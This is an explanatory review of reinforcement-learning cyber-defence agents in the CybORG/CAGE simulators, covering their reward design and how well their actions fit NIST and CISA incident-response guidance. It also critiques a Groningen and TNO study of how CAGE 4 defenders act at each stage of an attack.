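# Evaluating whether automated cyber-defence agents act in line with practitioner standards

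## Automated cyber defenders and the simulators that train them

An automated cyber defender is a program that responds to intrusions on a computer network without a person deciding each step. It watches the network and acts on machines that look suspicious. It may inspect a machine, delete the intruder's processes, rebuild the machine from a clean copy, or block traffic between parts of the network. Researchers mostly train these programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a higher numerical score. They call the defender the "blue agent" and the program that plays the intruder the "red agent", after the blue and red teams in military and industry exercises.

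An intrusion detector has a narrower job than an automated cyber defender. It sorts traffic or files into malicious and harmless and raises an alert, and somebody else decides how to respond. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) says the drawback of detection tools is that they offer no countermeasure against the attacker they have identified. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025), a review of 55 papers, excludes detection systems from the field because they make no decisions about defence.

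Evaluators can score a detector against labelled examples because each file either is malware or is not. They have no equivalent labels for responses, because a response's value depends on what the defender could have known at the time, how much the action disrupts the machine's users, and what the attacker does next. A needless rebuild is also more disruptive than a false alarm, because it takes a working server away from its users rather than wasting part of an analyst's morning.

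Security teams already automate some responses with playbooks, human-written procedures that fix which steps to take for a given kind of incident. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) describe playbooks in production that respond to a known attack signature by isolating or rebuilding a machine with no person in the loop. They know of no defender in production whose response rule came from reinforcement learning. A company or a military might run one without disclosing it, but the paper's account fits earlier reports. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that such agents were still not in practical use. A joint report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London described the agents' capabilities as rudimentary and the full ambition as years away. Experts interviewed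 for the report wanted, among other things, logs that let people review an agent's decisions and a way for an operator to redirect or stop it.

Testing has since moved some way towards real systems. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested learned defenders on a network of virtual machines under automated attack. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training environment should connect to the systems it represents. But nearly all the evidence that a learned defender could work still comes from simulators and small testbeds.

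### How a defender learns

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each step the defender receives an observation, a list of numbers that encodes what its sensors show. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses, turns that list into an action. The simulator carries out the action, lets the attacker move, and returns a new observation together with a reward, which is a single number. A fixed number of steps makes an episode, and the defender's score for the episode is the sum of its rewards:

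score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where T is the number of steps.

Suppose the observation shows an exploit on an office computer and the defender tries to remove the intruder. The removal works if the intruder had only limited access, and the defender loses no points. If the intruder had already taken full control, the removal fails and the defender loses a fraction of a point. Over many episodes, the training algorithm shifts the policy, usually a neural network, towards actions that tended to come before higher total rewards. Only these totals guide the training, and nothing in the training loop explains why one response is better than another.

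This takes at least thousands of rounds of practice, and possibly millions, according to Oesch and colleagues. Each round starts from a known state, runs to the end and then resets. Researchers can't reset a working office network a million times or schedule real intruders to attack it, so they train agents in a simulator, where the network exists only as a data structure. An emulated network, built from virtual machines that run real software, is more realistic but much slower to reset.

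Most of this work uses a simulator called CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. It keeps a record of every host (every machine on the network) with its address, connections and running services. When the attacker "exploits" a host, CybORG simply changes the record. This makes it fast, but designers have to choose every detail, including what the defender can see. Kiely and colleagues define their CybORG game as one in which the defender sees only part of the network. Oesch and colleagues, working with the same version, report that its default settings showed the defender every move the attacker made. They set detection odds they considered more realistic, such as a 50% chance of noticing a new user account and 5% for a new session. They found that the defender's performance depended on those odds, so a policy trained under the wrong ones may fail on a real network.

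### CAGE 2: one defender, one action per step

CybORG is best known through the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges. These are public competitions run by a working group of TTCP, a defence research programme shared by Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The second challenge, CAGE 2, opened in April 2022 and closed that July, according to the TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* (2022). The group wanted to attract machine-learning researchers from outside security by presenting the security problem as a game.

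The network in CAGE 2 belongs to a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets, or sections, with firewalls between them. One subnet holds user machines. Another holds the servers that support those users, along with the machine the defender works from. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server that keeps the factory running. The attacker begins with full control of one user machine and tries to reach the operational server.

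To disrupt the server, a move called Impact, the attacker must first discover the hosts in a subnet, discover the services on a host, exploit one of those services and escalate its privileges. An exploit usually gives the attacker limited, user-level access. Escalation turns that into root access, or full control, and never fails in CAGE 2. The defender therefore has only a short time between exploit and escalation when a light response is enough.

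It can take one action per step, from this list:

- Sleep does nothing, and Monitor sweeps the whole network for signs of activity.
- Analyse inspects one host in depth.
- Decoy places a fake service on a host to waste the attacker's time. There are eight kinds.
- Remove deletes an intruder that has user-level access. It fails against root access.
- Restore rebuilds the host and evicts the intruder at either level.

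The defender chooses among 2 + 13 × 11 = 145 actions, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024). Sleep and Monitor need no target, and each of the other 11 commands can be applied to any of the 13 hosts.

Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each step as

R = −0.1 (H − 1) − S − B − 10 I

Here H and S are the numbers of hosts and servers on which the attacker has root access. B is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, and I is 1 if the attacker carried out an Impact on the operational server; otherwise each is 0. Every term is a penalty or zero, so the best possible score is zero.

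If the attacker holds root access on two hosts and one server while the defender spends its turn restoring another machine, the reward for that step is −0.1 × (2 − 1) − 1 − 1 − 0 = −2.1. If the attacker had also hit the operational server, the reward would have been −12.1.

The "− 1" inside the bracket exempts User 0, the machine where the attacker starts, because the rules do not allow the defender to evict the attacker from it. Without the exemption, every defender would lose 0.1 points per step whatever it did, or 3 points over a 30-step episode. The best entrants lost slightly more than that in total over 30 steps against the more direct of the two active attackers.

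Under the formula, a defender loses no points for an intruder with user-level access until the intruder escalates. Analyse, Remove and Decoy carry no penalty but use up a turn, so a defender can run Remove on a healthy machine without losing points if nothing else was urgent. Restore carries a penalty of 1 point and saves 0.1 points per step on a user machine, so for that machine alone it improves the score only when more than ten steps remain. Near the end of an episode, the defender therefore scores better by leaving an intruder in full control of an office computer, unless the intruder is likely to move on from there to a server.

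The organisers ran each entry against three scripted attackers in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with a thousand episodes per setting. B-line is given the network layout and goes straight for the operational server. Meander has no map and tries to compromise every host in a subnet before moving on. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a quiet network alone. Almost every entry scored zero against Sleep, the best possible score.

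### CAGE 4: five defenders and a network with users

CAGE 4, which opened in February 2024, is larger and in several ways closer to a working organisation. Its organisers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, moved from one defender to a team because a single agent scales poorly to a large enterprise network (*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Four defenders guard one security zone each, and a fifth guards the three zones of the headquarters. No agent defends the contractor's network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, chosen at random for every episode so that a defender cannot memorise the layout. The organisers score each entry over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

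Actions now vary in length, whereas in CAGE 2 each took one turn. Analyse and Decoy take two steps, Remove three and Restore five, and a defender cannot cancel an action once it has begun. Monitor runs automatically at every step. Defenders can now also contain an intrusion by blocking traffic between zones, and blocking or reopening traffic takes one step. For the attacker, an exploit takes four steps and privilege escalation two. A defender that uses Analyse and then Remove on a host needs five steps, by which time an intruder that went straight for root access would already have it.

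Every host also has a simulated user, the "green agent", who works locally or connects to services. About 1% of users' actions set off a false alert, and occasionally a user opens a phishing email that lets in a new intruder. Most of the penalties depend on these users. The team loses points when they cannot work, cannot reach a service, or use a service that the attacker has compromised. It also loses points when the attacker uses Impact. Rice and colleagues found a further penalty of one point per Restore, which the published penalty tables leave out.

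The size of a penalty depends on which of the mission's three phases is under way. In the first, the penalty is 1 point each time a user in Operational Zone A tries to work and cannot. In the second, when that zone's own mission is active, it is 10 points. Under the rules as written, a five-step rebuild there could bring penalties of up to 5 points in the first phase and up to 50 in the second, if the user tries to work at every step.

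### The attacker's stages

The standard attacker in CAGE 4 keeps a label for each host it knows about, and later researchers have used these labels to describe how far an attack had progressed. The CAGE Challenge defines the labels in its *Red Overview* and gives the probability that the attacker picks each action on its reference page for the attacker. The table shows the main labels, the action that advances the attack from each one, and the probability that the attacker picks that action once it has chosen the host.

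| Label | What the attacker has | Action that advances the attack | Chance | Chance with suffix D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (known) | The host's address | Scan the host's services, which leads to S | 50% | 100% |
| S (scanned) | A list of the host's services | Exploit a service, which leads to U | 50% | 75% |
| U (user) | User-level access | Escalate privileges, which leads to R | 50% | 100% |
| R (root) | Root access | Impact or degrade services; the label stays R | 50% | 100% |

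The suffix D, as in KD or UD, means that the attacker has already scanned the host's subnet. The attacker doesn't need to scan again and spends those turns on the host itself, which is why the odds in the last column are higher. In a worked trace in CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, however, D goes only to the host that the attacker already knew when the scan succeeded. The attacker starts with one machine at U and scans the subnet, and that machine becomes UD. The nine machines that the scan finds get a plain K, although they are in the same subnet. The suffix doesn't indicate how much control the attacker has, so a host at U and a host at UD are equally compromised.

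A host stays at R after the attacker carries out an Impact on it, so damage has no separate label. A ninth label, F, marks a host on which the attacker can make no further progress.

The defenders never see these labels. For each host, they get one bit for whether monitoring flagged a malicious process and another for whether it flagged a malicious connection. They also get the mission phase, the state of the firewalls and short messages from their teammates. A researcher who reads the simulator's logs afterwards knows that a host was at R, but the defender may have had only a single alert at the time, possibly caused by a user copying files.

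### Score and conduct

CAGE 2 ranked its entries by a single score. Its results give grounds for doubting that a high score means an experienced incident responder, working from the written guidance of bodies such as NIST and CISA, would endorse what the defender did. Against B-line over 30 steps, the 95% confidence intervals of the three leading entries all lay between −3.64 and −3.36, but the entries behaved very differently. One mostly inspected hosts and removed intruders before they could escalate, while the other two placed decoys across the network. The leading entry also used more decoys in short episodes and more removal in long ones, though a real incident has no fixed number of steps.

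Perhaps all three ways of working are defensible, but neither the score nor a tally of actions can settle this. Kiely and colleagues note that two of their entries had much the same mix of actions, but that they could not conclude the strategies were alike without a record of what each defender had observed. A tally counts a Restore on a host with a confirmed root-level intruder the same as a Restore on a healthy host, and the CAGE 2 formula deducts 1 point for either.

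Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, warn that rewards combining many hand-set penalties and incentives risk unintentionally steering defenders towards worse and possibly riskier solutions. Oesch and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the list of actions. They note that little work has examined whether these actions would succeed in a real defence, or whether they are the right ones to automate.

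## What incident-response guidance asks for at each stage of an attack

The best-known public guidance on incident response comes from government agencies, which wrote it for teams of people. Four documents contain most of what an evaluator could hold an automated defender to:

- Cichonski, Millar and colleagues (2012), in *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, describe how to handle an incident from the first alert to the final report. This is revision 2 of SP 800-61, the incident guide of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
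- Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, replaced that guide with revision 3.
- CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) gives US civilian federal agencies a standard procedure. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps those agencies defend their networks.
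- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020) is the Canadian copy of AA20-245A, a joint advisory by the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It includes a list of common mistakes in handling incidents.

Private organisations may use the NIST guides voluntarily. The advisory is getting old, and CISA (2020) has archived its announcement of it with a warning that archived pages may not reflect current policy. But much of the advisory's reasoning about why haste can backfire also appears in the later documents.

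### What the 2025 revision changed

Cichonski and colleagues divided incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment stops an intrusion from spreading, eradication removes it, and recovery returns systems to normal service. The phases form a loop because teams use what they learn from one incident to prepare for the next.

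Nelson and colleagues think this description fits an earlier period, when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. Incidents now happen often, they write, and recovery can take weeks or months. They therefore spread the work across the six functions of NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The last three make up the response itself.

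Nelson and colleagues also left out much of the practical detail because, they argue, methods change too often and differ too much between organisations for one fixed document to cover. Most of their advice is in a table of short entries, each of which is a recommendation (something an organisation should do), a consideration (something it should think about doing) or a note. The current edition therefore gives an evaluator less detail than the old one for checking single actions against NIST's advice. For examples of playbooks, Nelson and colleagues refer readers to CISA, whose playbook follows the four phases of revision 2, so those phases are still in use even though NIST has replaced that guide.

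### Choosing how to contain an intrusion

Cichonski and colleagues give six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the damage or theft that could follow
- the need to preserve evidence
- the effect on services that staff and outside parties use
- the time and resources that the strategy takes
- how completely it would contain the intrusion
- how long the measure would stay in place, from an emergency fix that lasts four hours to a permanent change

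Suppose an intruder's program is running on a file server during the working day. The team could disconnect the server from the network, which takes minutes and cuts off the intruder. The contents of memory survive as long as the server stays switched on, but staff can't open their files. The team could instead block only the outside address that the program connects to. Staff could then keep working, but the intruder may have another way in. Rebuilding the server would remove the program and anything it left in memory, but would keep staff out for longer. Cichonski and colleagues attach no weights to their criteria, so two competent teams could choose differently. The better choice also depends on whether the server holds routine documents or medical records.

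CISA asks teams to consider much the same things. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations write their own criteria from factors such as how critical the machine is, how the incident has affected services and data, who the attacker seems to be, and how far the attack has got. The last factor gives official support to judging a response by the stage the attacker has reached, though it is only one of several.

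A training reward has to assign numbers to these trade-offs. CAGE 2's penalty for a rebuild is the same regardless of who was using the machine. CAGE 4 penalises interruptions to users, which is closer to the service availability criterion. Neither reward includes any credit for preserving evidence.

### Why responders investigate before they evict

In the joint advisory, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners warn that well-meaning administrators who rush to remove an intruder from a machine can alter or destroy volatile data, such as the contents of memory, that would have shown what the intruder did. Acting too soon can also alert the intruder, who may then hide or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware.

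Rebuilding a compromised machine can leave a defender with less information about an intrusion than it had before. Suppose an intruder has reached five machines, and the defender gets an alert from one and rebuilds it. The rebuild wipes the running processes and network connections that could have led the defender to the other four. The intruder sees the connection drop, carries on from another machine and changes tools, so the signature behind the first alert no longer works.

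CISA therefore says a team should move on to eradication only once it has accounted for every way the intruder could get back in, contained the activity well enough, and collected all the evidence. It explains that intruders often keep several back doors and can return to cleaned areas if the team coordinates the work badly. If new activity appears afterwards, the team should contain it and return to analysis.

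Nelson and colleagues similarly advise responders who are estimating the size of an incident to look for signs of compromise on other likely targets as well as on the machines they already know about, because a superficial search may let the incident continue elsewhere unnoticed. Cichonski and colleagues give another reason to collect evidence early, that people alter a machine as they investigate it. They write that an initial snapshot may do more to identify the problem than most other actions at that stage.

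The simulators leave out most of this reasoning. The standard attacker in CAGE 4 follows fixed probabilities, so an eviction cannot cause it to hide or do damage early. The defender has no memory or disk image to lose when it uses Restore. It has little reason to investigate first, except to check whether the host needs attention and whether a less disruptive action would be enough.

### When speed should win

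Cichonski and colleagues also call delayed containment dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems. Some organisations divert an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can study the intruder's actions. Cichonski and colleagues accept this if the legal department agrees it is feasible. They advise against any other way of monitoring an attacker, partly because an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses its machine to attack others. CISA limits sandboxing to advanced security teams.

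The case for speed is strongest when damage is under way or the intrusion is spreading. It is also strong when the repair is easy. Cichonski and colleagues consider an incident with a high impact on services and a low recovery effort ideal for immediate action. Haste also does less harm when the incident is small. Cichonski and colleagues say that most malware incidents do not merit formal evidence collection. CISA's playbook covers only incidents that are major or could still prove to be, and it excludes common malware on a single machine where serious harm to the country or the public is unlikely. A technician who wipes one laptop with an ordinary infection therefore does not go against this advice.

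Small and large incidents can look alike at first. One alert on one laptop may be common malware or the first visible part of an intrusion across the whole network. Cleaning the laptop is sensible if it has common malware, but if the intrusion is wider, it may be better to save the contents of its memory and look at the neighbouring machines. An evaluator who knows only the true state of the network therefore cannot tell whether rebuilding the laptop immediately was appropriate.

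Quick containment can cause further damage even when the team has identified the right machine. Cichonski and colleagues describe a malicious process that contacts another host at regular intervals. When a responder disconnects the infected machine, the contact fails, and the process may then overwrite or encrypt everything on the hard drive.

### Where the guidance conflicts

The guidance conflicts most clearly on blocking and passwords. CISA lists firewall changes, blocking sources of malware and changing administrators' passwords among the main containment activities. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners list pre-emptive blocking and pre-emptive password resets among the common mistakes. They explain that a blocked attacker can easily move to a new server, and the defender then loses sight of the traffic. A password reset achieves little if the intruder holds other accounts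 or has access to the directory that manages all of them.

One way to reconcile the two is to emphasise the word "pre-emptive". CISA recommends new passwords where the team suspects a compromise. The five agencies also recommend resets, if the team plans them to cover every compromised account and device. On this reading, they all support resets and differ only over doing them too early. But none of them says how much a team must know first, and an evaluator would need that threshold to mark a defender down for blocking traffic at step 12.

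The documents also differ on how long to leave an intruder in place. CISA asks defenders to identify as much of the attacker's activity as possible, while weighing the risk of letting the attacker stay until they know the full scope. Cichonski and colleagues are much less willing to wait. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners offer a middle option, in which a team that does not want to alert the attacker can reduce the privileges of the affected accounts instead of revoking them. Nelson and colleagues ask teams to balance quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker or investigating further, and add that every strategy has trade-offs.

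The order of steps is also somewhat flexible. The checklist by Cichonski and colleagues puts collecting evidence before containment, but they say it does not dictate an exact sequence. CISA counts capturing forensic images as part of containment and accepts that eradication and recovery may happen at the same time. A test that failed a defender only for taking steps out of order would be stricter than the guidance.

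### Responses by attack stage

The table lists this advice beside the stages of a simulated attack. None of the four documents uses those stages, so placing each response in a row required interpretation. A dagger (†) marks the cells and columns that rest wholly on interpretation. The simulated actions come from CAGE 2, except for traffic blocking, which CAGE 4 added.

| Attacker's progress | Responses that guidance supports | Conditions | Nearest simulated action † | No simulated action for † |
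|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of an intrusion | Monitor the network and learn what normal activity looks like. Teams with advanced skills may plant decoys. | † Do not disrupt users without a reason. | Sleep, Monitor, Decoy | Patching, staff training |
| Host known or scanned | Compare the alert with other logs. Rule out authorised work, such as an administrator's software update. | Verify that an incident has occurred before estimating its severity. | Monitor, Analyse, Decoy | Asking the administrator, patching the exposed service |
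| User-level access | Find out how the intruder got in and what else is affected. Isolate the host, delete the malware and disable breached accounts. | Save evidence before eradication if the incident may be major. Ordinary malware may not need this. | Analyse, Remove, block traffic | Memory and disk capture, disabling an account |
| Root access | Isolate affected systems, look for other back doors, rebuild from a clean copy and reset passwords. | Meet the three conditions that CISA sets for eradication. Leaders may have to approve the rebuild of a critical service. | Analyse, Restore, block traffic | Evidence capture, password resets, approval by a person |
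| Damage under way | Limit the damage, keep essential services going as far as possible, and restore them in the right order. | Weigh the loss of service that isolation would cause. Check backups before using them. | Restore, block traffic | Switching to a standby system, notification, escalation |
| Intruder evicted | Watch for re-entry, test the restored systems and review the response. | If the intruder returns, contain the activity and go back to analysis. | Monitor, Analyse | Confirmation by the system's owner, final report |

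CISA lists rebuilding among its eradication activities, so Restore seems to be the right type of action for a host where the attacker has root access. But CISA's three conditions for starting eradication concern the rest of the network as much as that host. An evaluator who counts every Restore on a root-level host as correct is therefore checking the type of action but not its timing.

The guidance also allows for more degrees of repair than the simulators do. Nelson and colleagues say recovery actions should account for timeliness, precision and reliability, and they contrast restoring only the affected files with restoring all of them. Teams can replace individual files, install patches or rebuild the whole system. They may have to replace the hardware if the attacker is highly sophisticated and they have not fully uncovered the attacker's methods. CybORG offers only Remove and Restore.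 On a real network, a responder may not know the intruder's level of access, so they may have good reason to rebuild a machine even if the intruder turns out to have had only user-level access.

### What a simulated defender cannot do

Password resets are perhaps the most important omission. On a real network, an intruder who has copied passwords may be able to log back in to a rebuilt machine. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners say a team should reset the passwords of all local accounts if it suspects that the attacker reached a domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network. They say the account that signs login tickets needs two resets because it has a two-password history, and the first change must spread through the network before the second is made. A defender trained in CAGE 2 doesn't have to learn any of this, because a single Restore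 clears the host.

Human responders also spend part of an incident talking to other people. CISA requires federal agencies to notify it within an hour of determining that an incident has occurred. Cichonski and colleagues list about a dozen parties that a team typically notifies, including the owner of the affected system and, where relevant, the legal department. If nobody answers, they advise the caller to try again, wait perhaps 15 minutes, then contact the team's manager, and continue up the management chain until someone responds. The CAGE 4 defenders can send each other short messages but cannot contact a person.

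Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leaders, rather than its responders, may hold the authority over high-impact actions, such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services, and that most incident policies specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. In CAGE 2, the defender can rebuild the operational server on any turn without asking anyone. A reviewer might agree that the rebuild was technically right but object that the defender had no authority to order it. The simulator's logs can help with the technical judgement, but they contain nothing about authority because no one in the game can grant or refuse permission.

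### Reviewing a response afterwards

Cichonski and colleagues also suggest several ways to measure a response team's performance. They warn that the number of incidents handled reflects the team's workload and is a poor measure of its quality. They suggest measuring how long each stage took, checking whether damage occurred before detection, and establishing whether the team found the actual cause. They also suggest reviewing the logs and reports to see whether the team followed its procedures, and asking both the team and the owner of the attacked system for their opinions.

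Incident-response guidance recommends that everyone involved in a major incident meet within several days afterward. Questions for the meeting include whether any action might have hindered the recovery and whether the documented procedures were adequate. Because the procedures are also under review, a team that departed from its playbook is not automatically at fault. The same would have to apply to an automated defender, since an action that no playbook lists could be a mistake or could reveal a gap in the playbook.

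A review of this kind needs a record of what the responders saw and did. Cichonski and colleagues want a team to document and timestamp every step, and Nelson and colleagues want it to protect those records against tampering. For an automated defender, the equivalent is a log that pairs each action with the observation that came before it. Kiely and colleagues lacked such a record when they compared the CAGE 2 entries.

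### Automated and AI-run responses

Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security tools carry out some containment actions automatically, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, and halting an infected container (a packaged application that runs separately from others). They suggest the same for some eradication actions, without giving examples. They list both suggestions as considerations, but make a firmer recommendation that organisations allow incident handlers to select actions manually, instead of the automated measures or in addition to them.

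All three examples affect a single file, machine or application, and a person could probably reverse them easily. Rebuilding a server in use or blocking all traffic between two zones is a bigger step. The entries on containment and eradication do not rule out such steps for an automated defender, but they set no conditions, such as how certain the defender must be, how much disruption it may cause or which decisions it must leave to a person. They also do not distinguish a fixed rule that somebody wrote and checked from a policy that a program learned by trial and error. Another entry lists AI, along with privacy and safety, among the risks that organisations should consider when making decisions about incidents.

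The advice on outside contractors may be the closest precedent for automated defenders. Nelson and colleagues say that an organisation that hires a company to respond on its behalf should define the company's authority to act in the contract, including restrictions on operational decisions such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an incident. An organisation could write similar restrictions for an automated defender, which would give an evaluator a definite rule to test it against.

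## Matching a defender's actions to the attacker's progress: the Groningen and TNO study

Guidance on incident response depends partly on how far an attacker has got, so one way to check a trained defender is to list what it does at each stage of an attack. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues did this for defenders trained on CAGE 4 in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*. The team included researchers from the University of Groningen and TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. They presented the work at a workshop in October 2025, and the proceedings came out in January 2026. They conclude that the defenders' responses matched the level of threat to some extent but fell short of cybersecurity best practice. Their observations are useful but support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

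### How the team trained and observed the defenders

Rigoni and colleagues compared four ways of training a team of defenders. Two of them, IPPO and MAPPO, are versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm. In IPPO, each defender learns on its own with the help of a critic, a second neural network that estimates how well things are going during training. MAPPO replaces these separate critics with a single central one, which has more information about the game than any one defender. MADDPG gives each defender its own critic but lets that critic use information about the whole game. QMIX learns a value for the team's combined actions.

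The researchers also varied the set-up by giving some defenders a form of memory and letting some send each other messages about their next action or the state of their zone. Some defenders earned rewards for their own zone instead of sharing the team's, or got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Episodes lasted 500 steps, as in the competition, and the researchers averaged results over five runs with different random seeds. One training run took about 30 hours, which limited how much they could tune. They tried three learning rates and three settings for how much later rewards count, but only with IPPO.

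The PPO methods scored best, with IPPO slightly ahead of MAPPO. Memory made the scores slightly worse, messages brought no lasting gain, and the alternative rewards lowered IPPO's scores.

The team identified the action the defenders chose most often for each of the attacker's states, which range from K (known) to RD (root access on a host whose subnet the attacker has already scanned). To make the pattern easier to read, the team masked the Sleep action.

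### What the defenders did at each stage

The defenders tended to choose milder actions, such as Analyse and Decoy, on hosts that the attacker only knew about or had scanned, and stronger actions on hosts where the attacker had user-level or root access. But they still used Analyse often in the RD state, which Rigoni and colleagues read as failing to respond appropriately to the threat. Defenders trained independently acted more consistently in each state, though the team did not consider these defenders' policies effective either.

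The team also looked for a correlation between the defenders' actions and the attacker's activity, and found none that was meaningful or consistent. This is difficult to reconcile with responses that grow stronger as the attack progresses. One possible explanation is that a defender's most frequent action can change even when its behaviour barely does. For example, a defender might choose Analyse 35% of the time and Restore 33% on scanned hosts, but Analyse 33% and Restore 35% on hosts where the attacker has root access. Its most frequent action would switch from mild to strong, but the correlation would be close to zero.

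The patterns in the most frequent actions stayed largely the same across the reward schemes, which Rigoni and colleagues take as a sign that the behaviour was robust. But the shared team reward led to substantially higher scores than the individual and hybrid ones. This also suggests that the most frequent action is too coarse a measure of how well a defender responds, since it differed little between defenders of such different quality.

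### Whether the policies fall short of best practice

Rigoni and colleagues do not say which best practice they mean. They cite no guidance on incident response, and all 14 references are to machine-learning research or CAGE 4. They also give no rule for scoring an action, so a reader cannot tell how often a defender may use Analyse at RD before it counts as a fault. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that validating such policies against operational standards is challenging.

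The study's main example of a poor response is also open to question. CISA and others advise responders to find an intruder's other ways in before evicting it, so inspecting a host under the attacker's full control can be the right thing to do. The argument against Analyse is that the attacker's only remaining moves on the host at RD are damaging ones, so delay can be harmful. Whether inspection is reasonable depends largely on what the defender does next. Few responders would object if it inspected the host once and then rebuilt it, but nearly all would object if it kept inspecting for the rest of the episode.

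A list of the most frequent actions cannot distinguish these cases, and it is also biased towards Analyse. A successful Restore evicts the attacker, so the host is no longer at RD. Analyse leaves the host at RD, where the defender can use it again. If a defender always analysed a host twice and then restored it, two thirds of its actions at RD would be Analyse, even though it always evicted the attacker.

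Leaving out Sleep creates a different problem, because it removes the steps on which a defender was free to act and did nothing. There was a good reason to leave it out. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator also records a Sleep when a defender is still busy with a longer action, so a raw count would mix idle steps with working ones. But suppose a defender has 100 free steps while the attacker holds root access on a host, and it uses Sleep on 95 of them, Restore on three and Analyse on two. Without the Sleeps, Restore is its most frequent action, which makes the defender look decisive.

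"Masked" could also mean that the team stopped the defenders from choosing Sleep. In that case the defenders had to take some other action at every free step, and they may have made some of the inspections at RD only because they could not choose Sleep. Rigoni and colleagues do not specify which they did. They also do not specify whether they counted the actions the defenders chose or the ones the simulator carried out. The two can differ because the simulator discards any action a defender chooses while it is still busy.

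### What the defenders could see

The study sorts the defenders' actions by a label that the defenders never saw, and the alerts they did see are a poor substitute for it. TTCP lists a 75% chance of an alert when the attacker scans a host's services quickly and 25% when it scans slowly. The standard attacker picks both equally often, so about half of these scans raise no alert. TTCP gives no alert probability for an exploit, an escalation or an Impact, although an attacker that touches a decoy triggers an alert. Under the rules as written, the most direct warnings come while the attacker is still exploring the network, and a defender has to infer the later stages.

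According to CAGE Challenge's *Observations*, when nothing triggers an alert during a step, the defender sees only its own last action and whether it worked. A host that the attacker has controlled for 50 steps can therefore look the same as a healthy one. False alerts add to the difficulty. If all 48 simulated users in the same page's sample network acted at every step and 1% of their actions set off a false alert, a 500-step episode would produce about 240 false alerts.

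An alert also disappears from the observation after the step on which it occurs. Rice and colleagues note that the team that won CAGE 4 got around this by keeping a flag on each suspicious host until the defender used Remove or Restore there. Most of the defenders in the Groningen and TNO study had no such record. Those with memory could have learned to keep one, but they scored slightly worse than the rest, possibly because of how the memory was implemented.

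So it is unclear why the defenders' most frequent action changed with the attacker's state. They may have picked up indirect signs of a compromise, such as alerts from an attacker scanning other hosts. But the mission phase could produce a similar pattern, because the attacker tends to control more hosts later in an episode and the penalties change with the phase. A defender that rebuilt more hosts in the later phases, regardless of alerts, would seem to respond more strongly to root access.

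Rigoni and colleagues write that their defenders also fell short of the top CAGE 4 entries, the best of which averaged −113.81 in the ranking that Rice and colleagues cite. Better-trained defenders might respond to the same attack quite differently, so the findings may not hold for learned defenders in general.

Some of the study's findings hold despite these objections. With enough data, a defender with completely fixed habits would have the same most frequent action at every state, so something that varied with the attacker's progress probably influenced these defenders. Their frequent use of Analyse at RD is a good reason to look at what they did before and after. The team's judgement that the policies are not ready for real networks is also reasonable, since nothing in the results shows that they are. The study did not measure whether the policies fall short of practitioner standards.

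### Judging by the true state and by the evidence

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. An attacker moves from scanning a server to gaining root access to it. The attacker's and defender's actions take as long as they do in CAGE 4, but the alerts are assumed to arrive three or four steps late.

The attacker finishes scanning the server at step 10. It exploits a service during steps 11 to 14, which gives it user-level access, and escalates to root access during steps 15 and 16.

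An evaluator judges the defender's actions by a simple rule that is stricter than the guidance. The right action is Sleep if nothing is wrong, Analyse if someone has scanned the server, Remove if an intruder has user-level access, and Restore if the intruder has root access. The evaluator applies the rule twice, to what had actually happened to the server and to what the defender's observations showed.

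| Step | True state | Evidence | Defender's action | Verdict by true state | Verdict by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Scanned | No alerts | Sleep | Wrong | Right |
| 13 | Scanned | Late alert about the scan | Analyse | Right | Right |
| 15 | User-level access | The inspection found nothing | Remove | Right | Wrong |
| 18 | Root access | Late alert about a malicious process | Remove | Wrong | Right |
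| 21 | Root access | The process survived Remove | Restore | Right | Right |

The defender scores three out of five when judged by the true state and four out of five when judged by the evidence. The two judgements agree only at steps 13 and 21.

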